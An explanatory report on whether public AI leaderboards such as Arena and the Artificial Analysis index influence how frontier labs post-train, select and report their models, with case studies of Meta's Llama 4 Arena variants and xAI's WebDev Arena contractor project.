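# Do public leaderboards shape how frontier AI labs post-train their models?

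## How a ranking could reach into training

An AI leaderboard is a public table that ranks AI models by their scores on a set of tests or by the votes of people who have compared their answers. Most of these models are large language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants. A handful of companies, called frontier labs, build the most capable ones. These labs, which include OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI, quote their leaderboard positions when they launch a model.

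Labs quote their ranks for publicity, but it is harder to establish whether the rankings also affect how they make their models. The answer depends mostly on post-training, the work that turns a raw text predictor into a product. Labs do most of that work in private, so outsiders have to reason from a few published recipes, some testimony, and the models' behaviour.

### From raw model to release

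A lab first pretrains a language model by having it predict the next fragment of text across trillions of words. The pretrained model has absorbed many facts but is almost useless at following instructions. Given a question, it may continue with more questions. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's guide to the later stages of training, calls this "knowledge without behavior". Everything the lab does to the model after pretraining counts as post-training.

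Fine-tuning on examples usually comes first. The lab gathers prompts, pairs each with a good answer, and trains the model to imitate the answers. People write some of these answers and other AI models write many more. *Olmo 3* (2025) gives the whole recipe for Olmo 3, an unusually open model from the Allen Institute for AI. At this stage, the larger version of its reasoning model was trained on about 2.25 million examples, a third of them from a single collection of mathematics problems.

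In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model isn't given answers to copy. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a loop in which the lab gives the model a prompt, rates the responses it writes, and updates it to make responses like the higher-rated ones more likely. The rating is the reward, so what the model learns depends heavily on where the rating comes from.

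The training signal can come from human preference. People compare pairs of answers and pick the better one, and the lab trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict their picks. The reward model then grades more answers than people have time to read. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A related method that takes less compute, direct preference optimization, trains on the pairs without a separate reward model.

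The reward can also come from an automatic grader, which checks a maths answer against a key or runs a program against its tests. A set of tasks with such a grader is called a training environment. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that the language model's developers chose graders over human preference because every prompt they had could be checked unambiguously. They therefore didn't need a reward model, whose noise could have dominated the training signal. Other labs combine graders with human preference. OpenAI says its rewards cover correctness, helpfulness, safety, agreement with its published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like the answer, and that the relative weights shape how the finished model behaves.

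The choice of reward affects test scores, and can raise one while lowering another. *Olmo 3* reports results for its larger reasoning model after each stage of training. On AlpacaEval 2, where an AI judge compares chat answers, the model scored 69.1 after fine-tuning and 78.6 after preference tuning. Reinforcement learning with graders then lowered the score to 74.2, and a longer run of the same training lowered it to 69.1. Over the same four stages, the model's score on AIME 2025, a set of competition maths problems, rose from 66.2 to 70.7, 72.5 and finally 78.1. A team aiming for achat ranking would have stopped after preference tuning, while a team aiming for a maths ranking would have continued through the longer run.

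Developers can only make such decisions if they measure constantly. The Olmo 3 team used 10 to 20% of its computing budget for evaluation while working out the recipe on a small version of the model. At OpenAI, staff test many small changes to ChatGPT's model separately and combine the promising ones into a candidate. They run the candidate through datasets on maths, coding, chat and personality, which the company treats as a proxy for usefulness. Experienced staff then talk to it at length, in what they call "vibe checks", others check its safety, and a small number of users try it in an A/B test, a side-by-side trial against the current model. People then decide whether to release it.

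### Scored tests, user votes, and what a high place is worth

Many leaderboards are based on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is a prominent example. According to *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*, version 4.0 averaged ten benchmarks, from graduate-level science questions to command-line coding, and Artificial Analysis gave every model identical prompts. The company had just dropped three older tests because the best models had nearly mastered them. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, for example, had scored about 97% on AIME 2025.

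Arena, first called Chatbot Arena and later LMArena, ranks models by votes. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and picks one. Arena turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that infers each contestant's strength from who beat whom. There is no answer key for a model to memorise, but a developer can study what voters like.

The two leaderboard designs closely resemble the two sources of reward. A scored test is an automatic grader whose results are public, and votes between two answers are the kind of data labs use to train reward models. A lab that wanted to train for a ranking could use either design as a source of reward with little change.

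A lab might well want its models to rank high. TechCrunch's *The leaderboard "you can't game," funded by the companies it ranks* says Arena influences "funding, launches, and PR cycles". Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who studies benchmarks, writes in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* that technology chief executives now recite scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 14,042 college-level questions, to their shareholders. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) cites earlier work in which leaderboard rank correlated with commercial adoption, though a better model would presumably both rank higher and sell more. *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) says companies reportedly spend hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to top tests such as ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. A high rank plausibly helps with hiring too, but this is a guess based on how closely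 researchers follow leaderboards.

Labs also pay directly for this kind of measurement. LMArena (2026) announced in January that OpenAI, Google and xAI had used its evaluations to improve their models, and that its paid service was bringing in revenue at a rate of $30 million a year. In *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, Constantin (2026) put the figure at $100 million by June. LMArena, which sells the evaluations, made the January claim in a press release and did not specify what the labs changed or whether the public ranking played any part. Still, the company that runs the best-known vote ranking advertises its evaluations as a tool for developing models.

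### Four routes of influence

A leaderboard could affect which tasks a lab trains on, what it rewards, which candidate model it selects, or only what it reports. The examples in the table are invented.

| Route | Invented example | Effect on the model that users get |
|---|---|---|
| Training tasks | A lab trails on a coding leaderboard and buys 50,000 practice problems in the same format. | Its training changes. |
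| Reward | A lab trains its reward model on a leaderboard's votes, and its chatbot picks up the tone that voters favour. | Its training changes. |
| Selection | A lab has two finished candidates and ships the one that scores higher on a public index. | Users get a different candidate. |
| Reporting | A lab gives an unchanged model ten attempts at each question and publishes the best result. | None. |

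The crudest use of training tasks is to train on the test itself. Researchers call any presence of test questions or answers in the training data contamination, whether or not it was intended. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* treats deliberate contamination as election fraud, with a leaderboard's datasets as voters and the models as candidates. It computes how many datasets a developer would have to train on to put a chosen model first. A subtler method is to pick training examples that closely resemble the test questions, without including the questions themselves. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) says this has effects similar to memorisation.

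Even an honest developer's training data will drift toward the tests used to choose it. When the Olmo 3 team searched for the best mixture of pretraining text, they tried guiding the search with different sets of tests. Sets weighted toward question answering, maths or coding each produced a mixture that favoured the matching ability. Nothing about this mechanism is specific to pretraining, so it could also affect post-training.

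For the reward route, *Rufus-Air* (2026) describes a final round of RLHF that did not train on Arena's material but used some of it to monitor the model. Arena's released human votes were one of three sources of prompts considered for that round. After trial runs, the developers chose a different collection, with 75,815 prompts. Every five training steps, they checked the model on prompts from Arena-Hard v2, a benchmark that grew out of Arena, and tracked how their reward model scored the answers.

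Selection is probably the easiest route to overlook, because no one has to train on anything suspicious. Stanford HAI's *Squashing Fantastic Bugs* warns that developers who rely on flawed benchmark scores may put resources into weaker models or hold back good ones. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls the gradual version "adaptive overfitting". A team tests, adjusts, and tests again, and information about the benchmark leaks into the model through the team's decisions. In their work on long documents, the Olmo 3 developers guarded against this by using one test suite to guide development and keeping another unseen until the end, though they admit that the two overlapped somewhat.

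Choosing the top-scoring model also means selecting partly for luck. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, the Olmo 3 team found that scores from repeated runs of the same model had a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, averaged over 14 models. Suppose a lab has five equally good candidates and tests each once. If the errors are independent and roughly bell-shaped, the best score will be, on average, about 1.7 points above the candidates' true level, even though the chosen model is no better than the others. Few benchmark designers check for this kind of noise. *Measuring what matters* reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that only 16% used statistical tests in their comparisons.

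The way a model is tested and reported can raise its rank without changing the model that users get. The harness, which is the software around a model during a test, sets the model's tools, memory and number of attempts, and a generous harness can raise a score a lot. A lab can also submit a version that it never releases, or publish only the tests that went well. A suspicious-looking rank alone is therefore not evidence about training.

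### Goodhart's law, and Hardt's partial defence

The usual worry about all four routes is Goodhart's law, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives in its familiar wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Critics of leaderboards often invoke it. *The Trust Paradox* (2026), an interview study of how computer scientists use these rankings, cites earlier work that applies the law to research priorities as well as to scores.

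Hardt accepts the criticism but draws a less gloomy conclusion. In an October 2026 interview for Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art*, he called benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning." He considers them fundamentally broken but fixable, and thinks they drive progress despite their flaws. He makes the longer argument in an essay for the Max Planck Institute. According to statistical theory, researchers should have kept their test sets locked away, but they put them on the internet and competed over them for years, and the field still advanced.

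His best evidence is ImageNet, the dominant image-recognition test of the 2010s. Researchers later found that models which ranked higher on ImageNet also ranked higher on many other datasets. Some built ImageNot, a collection of noisy web images the same size as ImageNet but as different as possible in other ways. When they retrained the main models of the period on it from scratch, the models ranked in the same order. The scores did not carry over from one dataset to another, but the ranking remained sound after years of competition.

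Hardt doubts that language models have the same protection. They train on huge, barely curated crawls of the web, so nobody outside the lab can tell how well a given model's training prepared it for the test. He proposes fine-tuning every model on the same task-specific data before comparing them. In rankings that combine many tasks, adding a few weak models can also change the order of the top ones.

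A leaderboard can influence training without making the model worse. A lab that buys coding problems because it trails on a coding leaderboard may end up with a model that is better at coding. Goodhart's law predicts trouble when scores stop tracking skill, and how often that happens is an empirical question.

### What would count as evidence

A launch post that quotes a rank is the weakest evidence. It shows that someone at the lab expected the number to impress readers, which is evidence about how the lab reports results, not how it trains models. Testimony from staff is stronger evidence because they have seen the work, but one employee sees one team, some former employees have grievances, and "training for the benchmark" can mean anything from copying its questions to keeping an eye on a chart. Internal documents, such as instructions to contractors or a list of launch targets, are stronger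 evidence than recollection because they were written at the time for people who had to act on them. They show what the lab intended, though they may not show that the effort changed the model.

If a model does well on published questions and clearly worse on new ones of equal difficulty, its training taught it something about the test beyond the skill being tested. This evidence doesn't depend on anyone's candour, though it can leave the cause unclear. The Olmo 3 developers found complete validation and test sets in widely used public training collections, so a lab can train on a benchmark by accident. Leaks also don't always raise scores. The same team found that all of GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, had got into their data, and their model scored better on it after they removed the leaked copies.

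The strongest evidence would be a change in behaviour that follows a change in scoring. Most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Suppose a prominent leaderboard began to subtract points for wrong answers, and over the next year the labs that cared about it released models that answered "I don't know" more often, while other labs did not. That would be close to an experiment, provided the trend had not begun before the scoring changed.

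It would also help with the main confound, that labs and leaderboards may both be following what customers want. If businesses want help with coding, labs will buy coding environments and leaderboard operators will add coding tests, even if no lab looks at the rankings. This is plausible, since *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index* reports that Artificial Analysis rebuilt its index to better reflect how models perform in real use, and labs sell to the same users. Labs may also influence leaderboards, since Arena's paying customers include the companies it ranks.

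Two kinds of case can show whether labs are responding to a leaderboard or to customer demand. In the first, the ranking rewards something customers don't care about or dislike, and labs then supply it. In the second, the leaderboard operator suddenly rewrites the scoring rules, which helps because demand rarely shifts on the same day. Even the second test can fail, because the operator may have changed the rules in response to customer complaints that the labs will also have heard.

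## Llama 4 and private testing on Chatbot Arena

In April 2025 Meta took second place on Chatbot Arena with an unreleased version of its Llama 4 model. The downloadable version came 32nd. Later that month a group of researchers published evidence that Meta had privately tested 27 versions on Arena before the launch, and that other large labs had done the same on a smaller scale. Arena's operators disputed much of the study. The two sides disagree mainly about how much a lab gains by testing many models and publishing only the best score.

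### How votes become a score

Arena calls each comparison between two anonymous answers a battle. It ranks models with the Bradley-Terry model, which accounts for the strength of each opponent. Ranking by the share of battles won would overrate a model that mostly met weak opponents. Bradley-Terry assumes that the chance of A beating B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths, and a program finds the strengths that best fit all the recorded votes. Two models can be compared even if they have never met, as long as a chain of shared opponents connects them.

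Arena converts the strengths into scores on a scale like that of chess ratings, where only differences matter:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((score of B − score of A) / 400))

A model that leads another by 10 points should win about 51% of their battles, and one that leads by 100 points should win about 64%. Models ranked next to each other are often only a few points apart, so a typical voter would hardly notice the difference between them.

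Each score is also an estimate from a limited number of votes. Ignoring ties and uncertainty in the opponents' scores, the standard error for a model that wins about half its battles is roughly 347 points divided by the square root of the number of votes, or about 10 points after 1,200 votes and 5 after 4,800. Arena adds a model to the leaderboard once its score has settled, which takes at least 1,000 votes.

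Voters respond to an answer's length and formatting as well as its content. Arena therefore offers a setting called style control, which estimates how much length and formatting affect the votes and removes that effect from the scores.

### The two versions of Maverick

Meta released two Llama 4 models, Scout and the larger Maverick, in early April 2025. Its launch post, which the programmer Simon Willison copied to his blog, advertised "an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena". (People loosely call Arena scores Elo, after an older chess rating method.) The 1417 score put the experimental Maverick second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*.

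People who ran Maverick outside Chatbot Arena soon complained that it performed very differently. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that they saw the gap even when they used the standing instructions Meta recommended. Meta had partly disclosed the difference. Its launch post used the word "experimental", and heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that a label described the tested model as optimised for conversation. Arena's rules did not specifically forbid customised models. When The Verge asked about the customised model, Meta said that it tries out many versions.

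On 8 April, Arena published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's battles. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), it criticized Meta's interpretation of its policy and said the company should have made it clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena promised to tighten its rules and added the downloadable Maverick to the ranking.

In the published battles, an experimental model wrote long, heavily formatted answers with frequent emojis, a style the released model lacked. By 12 April, the released Maverick ranked 32nd. Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* lists GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro among the models above it, most of which had been out for some time.

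Length and formatting explain only part of the drop. With style control on, the experimental version fell from second place to fifth, still far above 32nd. Either it was also better in substance, or voters liked something about its manner that style control doesn't measure, such as warmth or enthusiasm. The published ranks aren't enough to tell which.

A rank of 32nd also makes the released model look worse than it was. The Decoder notes that score differences on Arena are often marginal, and that older Qwen 2.5 models ranked above Anthropic's widely used Claude 3.7 Sonnet at the time. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which uses scored tests, Maverick had 49 points at launch, one fewer than GPT-4o and more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The released Maverick therefore did reasonably well on scored tests but much worse in Arena votes, where another version Meta had made did very well.

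A more serious accusation, that Meta had trained Llama 4 on questions from standard tests, circulated at the same time. Ahmad Al-Dahle, then Meta's head of generative AI, denied it, saying "that's simply not true and we would never do that." He attributed the models' uneven quality to services that had not finished setting them up. Training on test questions could not explain the Arena result, because Arena has no fixed questions with an answer key.

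Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times in January 2026 that the "results were fudged a little bit", according to Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*. He said that the team had raised its scores by entering different versions of the model in different tests. He also said that Mark Zuckerberg "basically lost confidence in everyone who was involved" and sidelined the whole generative AI organisation. Kahn (2026), in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*, writes that Meta later admitted to using specialised, unreleased versions to raise its scores.

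LeCun's seniority gives his words weight, but he probably didn't witness what he described. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* notes that, by his own account, he had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models after the first Llama. He was also leaving on poor terms to start a company built on a rival approach. Still, his description fits what Arena had already shown. He described which model Meta entered for which test, which doesn't support the accusation that Meta trained on the test questions.

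### Twenty-seven private variants

Meta had tested other versions on Arena besides the experimental Maverick. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined about 2 million battles from January 2024 to April 2025, involving 243 models from 42 providers. Most of the data came from Arena's public releases, which leave out battles with unreleased models, so the researchers also collected about 5,800 battles from the site between January and March 2025. They asked the anonymous models who had made them, and attributed a model to a company if its answers consistently named that company.

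By this count, Meta had 27 private variants on the main Arena in the run-up to Llama 4, and Google had 10. Meta had another 16 on Arena's separate leaderboard for image understanding, for a total of 43. The researchers found no private models from academic labs. The totals are approximate because models sometimes misstate who made them. The three months also happened to include Meta's largest launch of the year. The later conference version of *The Leaderboard Illusion*, at NeurIPS 2025, keeps the figure of 27, but its abstract refers to "one provider" instead of Meta.

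Arena let providers see the scores of their private variants and did not require them to publish the poor ones, so a company could test many variants and publish the score of only one. Singh and colleagues suspect that labs had done this for some time, because first place changed hands faster than ordinary development would allow. A Gemini model took first place on 14 November 2024, a new version of GPT-4o took it on 20 November, and another Gemini took it back the next day. Google could hardly have developed the second Gemini from scratch in a week, but it may have had several models in progress, and the dates alone don't show how it chose which to publish.

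Singh and colleagues' other main complaint is that Arena gives some companies much more data than others. Every battle sends a prompt to two models, and a company that runs its own model sees every prompt the model receives. They estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, together received 29.7%. Part of the gap arose because Arena showed some models more often. On its busiest day, a Google or OpenAI model appeared in up to 34% of battles, while the highest daily figure for Reka, a small startup, was 3.3%. Private variants increase a company's share further. When the researchers put three of their own on the site instead of one, their share of prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

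Cohere, an AI company whose models compete on Arena, led the study and supplied some of the data. Its researchers disclose this and say they began investigating after one of Cohere's models seemed to appear too rarely. Their interest in the outcome is a reason to look closely at their interpretation, but LMArena did not dispute the count of 27 in its published reply.

### Training on Arena's prompts

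More Arena data matters only if it helps a model win, and it can, because visitors often repeat prompts even though they can ask anything. Singh and colleagues found that 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January 2025, and 9% reappeared in the same or very similar form. Arena's visitors also have particular interests. One released set of 33,000 conversations contained dozens of questions about Star Trek and none that mentioned Chaucer.

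To measure the benefit, the researchers fine-tuned the same 7-billion-parameter model three times, with the same run length and total amount of data. Arena data made up 0%, 30% or 70% of the mixture, and the rest came from Cohere's ordinary training examples in maths, coding, languages and instruction following. They then compared the three models with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult English prompts taken from Arena, with GPT-4o as the judge.

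| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose 112% in relative terms, while the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, fell slightly. Singh and colleagues conclude that the gain on Arena didn't carry over to general ability.

The first half of that conclusion is stronger than the second. The controlled experiment leaves little doubt that training on Arena data improves a model's performance on Arena-like prompts, as judged by GPT-4o. But MMLU is a poor test of whether the model improved in other ways. Its questions are multiple choice, so a model could become much better at explaining, planning or writing and still score the same. Ordinary chat prompts from a source other than Arena would have been more informative. The baseline model, trained without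 Arena data, was also weak. It lost three out of four battles, and a frontier model with extensive post-training would have less room to improve.

Singh and colleagues call their estimate conservative because they think some companies have five to ten times as much Arena data as the study used. They also note that a lab could benefit without training on the prompts, by using them to decide how much maths or coding to include in its training data, or by having another model write similar ones. They write that this is "likely", but their evidence doesn't establish that any frontier lab did it.

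### The operators' reply

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* answers the study point by point, and some of its corrections are fair. The 112% gain was measured on ArenaHard, which uses a fixed set of prompts and an AI judge, not on Arena itself. ArenaHard's rankings have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's, but that figure comes from models that nobody had tuned for this comparison. The correlation could weaken once developers train on similar prompts.

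The dispute over open models is mostly about definitions. LMArena objects to a figure of 8.8% for open-source models and gives 40.9% for all open models. Singh and colleagues listed fully open-source models (8.9%) and open-weight models (29.7%) separately. Together they total 38.6%, close to LMArena's number.

On favouritism, LMArena says that any provider may test as many variants as its system can handle, that it published this policy in March 2024, and that big labs submit more models because they build more. It also says it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since the start of 2025, counting vision models, which was two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI. This weakens the claim that the rules shut smaller companies out. Cohere's researchers reply, in effect, that a policy helps only those who know about it. They say they learned of multiple private tests in late 2024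 and had run none before their own experiment. LMArena also accepts that it showed the best models more often, saying this made the site better for users, which explains why providers received unequal amounts of data but doesn't remove the inequality.

LMArena also writes in its reply that it has always published results only for publicly available models. This is hard to reconcile with the Llama 4 episode, since an unreleased version of Maverick ranked second three weeks before the reply.

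The largest disagreement is over how many points a lab can gain from private testing. Singh and colleagues simulated private testing and reported a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 variants. The same paper also gives a gain of about 50 points for 20 variants, and the two figures can't both be right under the same assumptions. LMArena responded that the simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores and was not based on real Arena data. In its own analysis, LMArena found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which disappears as new votes come in.

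### How much luck is worth

Luck inflates the top score among equally good models on Arena, just as it does on a scored test. If each score has a standard error of 10 points and the errors are independent and normally distributed, the best score will be too high on average by about 6 points with two variants, 15 points with 10 variants, and 20 points with 27 variants. A 20-point lead means winning about 53% of votes, but it can cover several places on a crowded leaderboard.

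In March 2025, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a Cohere model, to the live Chatbot Arena without telling the operators. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena objects that the margins of error overlap, so the difference is ordinary statistical noise. That is correct, but it doesn't help LMArena's case much, because a lab that publishes only its best score benefits from the noise.

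LMArena's figure of 11 points fits this arithmetic reasonably well. With 3,000 votes, the standard error falls to about 6 points, and the best of 50 equally good variants should score about 14 points too high. The advantage also fades as new votes come in. If a model's first 1,200 votes put its score 20 points too high, and it collects 2,000 new votes after release, the combined score will be only about 7.5 points too high. After 10,000 new votes, the error will be about 2 points. Luck therefore matters most in the first days after a launch, when journalists and customers are most likely to look at the ranking.

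Voting noise alone does not explain the much larger figures in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. To gain 100 points from 10 variants, the scores would need a standard deviation of about 65 points, far more than voting noise produces once a model has 1,000 votes. The simulated variants must also have differed in real strength, which the paper's equations allow. The two sides' results differ largely because LMArena calculated how much of a winning score is luck, while Singh and colleagues also counted the benefit of finding a better model.

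### When the variants really differ

According to Singh and colleagues, a lab usually finishes development with several versions of a model that perform about equally well overall but have different strengths, and a clear lead on Arena can decide which one it releases. They tested two late versions of Aya-Vision-32B that both did well on Cohere's internal measures. One scored 1097 on Arena and the other 1059, with nine models in between. The gap is about 2.2 times its standard error, so some of it is probably real, although the researchers chose this pair to illustrate the extremes.

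Suppose the true strengths of a lab's variants have a standard deviation of 20 points, and each measurement still has a standard error of 10. True differences then account for four-fifths of the variance in the scores (400 out of 500) and, on average, four-fifths of the winner's lead over the typical variant.

| Variants tested | Equal variants: gain from luck | Unequal variants: real gain | Unequal variants: gain from luck |
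|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 points | 10 points | 3 points |
| 10 | 15 points | 28 points | 7 points |
| 27 | 20 points | 36 points | 9 points |
| 50 | 22 points | 40 points | 10 points |

The 20-point spread is an assumption, and nobody outside the labs knows the true figure. With any sizeable spread, though, part of the winner's lead is a real advantage with voters that fresh votes will not remove, and that share grows as the variants differ more. At a 20-point spread, a lab that tests 27 variants and releases the winner gives its users a model that rates 36 points higher with Arena's voters than one picked at random.

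A lab can also repeat the process. If the variants with warmer, longer answers do best, the team can make the next batch even warmer and longer, or start the next round of post-training from the winner. If a lab ran two rounds of 10 variants, with the same spread of true strength in each, the expected real gain would be about 55 points, enough to win 58% of battles against the original model. The votes steer the training even if no Arena prompts are in the training data. They act as a reward does in reinforcement learning, except that people in the lab make the updates between rounds.

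LMArena regards this as a service. In its reply, it says that Arena helps providers find their best models, "and that is a good thing". It also says, in an introduction to the platform, that testing under codenames helps companies "learn about what to release publicly". If Arena's voters want roughly what the lab's customers want, the practice is ordinary product testing with an unusually large panel. But they may not, because voters judge a single exchange quickly, often on a puzzle or a test question, and don't have to keep using the model afterwards. The experimental Maverick suggests how far a lab can tailor a model to voters' taste, and Meta chose to release a different one even though it had good reason to want a popular product.

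### Private testing since 2025

Arena has changed its rules several times, and private testing continues. Its policy of 8 September 2025 introduced a mark for models that had collected votes before release, whose scores would count as "preliminary" until they had enough new votes (LMArena, 2025). Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that the mark went live on 18 September. The change directly addresses the part of the gain that comes from luck.

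A second change, in place by the 30 April 2026 version of Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), addresses the Maverick problem. A provider can put a model on the leaderboard shortly before its official release only if it confirms in writing that the model is identical to the one it intends to release, and it must release that model within two weeks. If the two differ, Arena removes the entry until it has tested the model again. Under this rule, Meta would have had to release the experimental Maverick or lose second place.

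The policy in force in October 2026, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, keeps both rules. It still allows a provider to test several unreleased variants anonymously, with no limit except the system's capacity, and to withdraw a variant before it has enough votes. Arena sends the results to the provider privately. It also shares the conversations with providers "to help them improve their models".

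Singh and colleagues had made five recommendations, and Arena has followed some of them more closely than others.

| Recommendation in 2025 | Arena's position in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private variants | Not adopted: results for unreleased models go only to the provider |
| Set a public limit on private variants, for example three at a time | Not adopted: no fixed number |
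| Retire open and proprietary models at equal rates | No quota: Arena retires models that are unavailable, superseded or outclassed on price and score |
| Show models in a fairer way | Partly adopted: each public model now typically has the same chance of appearing |
| List all retired models | Adopted: a public list |

Arena has also changed how it calculates scores. In July 2025 it began giving less weight to battles between models that appear very often, which widened the margins of error and produced more ties. In May 2026 it started counting votes from battles that interrupt ordinary one-to-one chats. It found that voters in these battles favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model they had been talking to, so it added corrections for both. In June 2026 it launched a leaderboard for agents, which carry out longer tasks with tools. This leaderboard draws on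 behaviour such as whether users download the files a model produces. Emojis would probably do less to raise a model's score there, but a lab could study this behaviour just as it studies votes.

According to its changelog, Arena added five dated versions of one Amazon chat model to its text leaderboard between October 2025 and March 2026, all with "experimental" in their names. These entries were public, so they are not evidence of hidden testing, but they suggest that at least one large company treats Arena as a regular part of development, with a new version every month or so.

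### Which routes the evidence supports

The evidence is strongest for an effect on how Meta reported its results. Arena, LeCun and Kahn all describe Meta advertising one model's score and releasing a different model. The second-place ranking did not change the version of Maverick that people downloaded.

The evidence that labs use Arena to choose which model to release is good but less direct. Labs test many variants, Arena tells them privately which ones voters prefer, and Arena says this helps them decide what to release. Singh and colleagues, who have worked on such decisions at Cohere, say that a strong Arena result can be the deciding factor. But there is no documented case of a frontier lab releasing one candidate instead of another because of its Arena score. Llama 4 is not an example, because Meta did not release the version that did best with voters.

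The fine-tuning experiment shows that Arena data would help a lab that used it for training tasks, and Arena's policy confirms that labs receive such data, but whether they train on it is unknown. There is slightly more evidence that the leaderboard influences the reward. *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts* describes the final stage of Llama 4's post-training as direct preference optimization, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Arena says that Meta customised the experimental version for human preference, and a lab could do that by changing which answers count as better in this stage. Meta has not said how it made the version, so this method is a guess, but it is clear enough that Meta shaped the model for Arena's voters, and it did not release that model to its users.

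Arena now requires the model it ranks to be identical to the one the lab releases, which makes it harder for a lab to earn a high place with a model tuned for voters and give the public a different one.

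## xAI's contractors and what developers say about training for benchmarks

In July 2025 Business Insider reported on internal documents from a project to move Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, above Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet on WebDev Arena, Arena's leaderboard for web development. xAI had hired contractors for the project through Scale AI, which recruits people to write and grade training material. Meta's private variants on Chatbot Arena had raised questions about which model a lab submits, while the xAI project concerned an earlier step, the making of training material.

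### The WebDev Arena project

On WebDev Arena, a visitor describes a web page or small app, two anonymous models each build it, and the visitor votes for the better result. Contractors on Scale's Outlier platform allegedly supplied prompts that mirrored these tasks, according to *Grok 3 Overtakes Coding Leaderboards Amid Benchmark Scrutiny*, a second-hand account from AI CERTs, which sells professional certificates. Critics called this "hillclimbing", the field's usual term for repeatedly adjusting a model to raise one chosen score.

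A lab could use such material from a single contractor project as fine-tuning examples, as comparisons for training a reward model, and as a private test for choosing between candidate models.

The documents are evidence of what xAI wanted, but they don't show what it did with the material. It may have used all or some of it, or dropped it after a disappointing trial.

LMArena's chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, defended the practice and said that collecting data through contractors is a normal part of developing a model. He was well placed to know what labs do, but he also had reason not to object, since his company depended on the labs' cooperation and began selling them evaluations that September. By January 2026 investors valued the company at $1.7 billion, according to Latent Space's *[State of Evals] LMArena's $1.7B Vision* (2026). Sara Hooker, who worked on the Cohere-led study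 of Arena, objected that prestige can distort progress when leaderboards drive what labs plan to build. She was not neutral either, since her former employer competes with xAI. The two statements are compatible, because a practice can be normal in the industry and still distort its progress.

The effect on Grok's rank is hard to establish. AI CERTs links the project to Grok 3, which debuted first in Chatbot Arena's coding ranking in February 2025 with about 1,400 points, five months before the story came out. New Gemini and Claude models later retook the top places on several days. Futurism's *Leaderboard of Legends* reports that Grok 4, released in July, came third in LMArena's overall and text rankings. None of these rankings is from WebDev Arena, so they can't show whether the contractors' work helped.

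Even a jump on WebDev Arena would have had several possible causes. Palazzolo's *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* reports that xAI said it used ten times as much computing power on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as for Grok 3. An increase that large could easily hide the effect of one contractor project.

It is also unclear whether xAI wanted the rank for its own sake or wanted Claude's customers. Claude was the obvious commercial target. On Lenny's Podcast's *The $1B Al company training ChatGPT, Claude & Gemini* (2025), the host, Lenny Rachitsky, remarked that every AI coding product had been built on Claude because it was so good. xAI's later conduct suggests that it wanted Claude's abilities more generally. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's xAI reportedly trained its coding models on Claude outputs*, which summarises reporting by The Information, xAI did this training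 for months. After Anthropic cut off its access in January 2026, xAI engineers reportedly carried on through personal accounts and an intermediary service. Training on a rival's answers to coding problems is a more direct way to catch up with that rival than to win votes on web pages.

If that was the aim, xAI had not fully achieved it by the spring. Bloomberg's *Musk Makes $60 Billion Gamble After xAI Slips Behind in Coding* (2026) cites unnamed people who said some engineers at SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, were slow to adopt Grok because rival tools worked better, and some xAI staff coded with Claude. These engineers and staff could choose their tools after using them on real work, so their preference is more informative than a vote on a single web page, although Bloomberg doesn't say how many of them there were.

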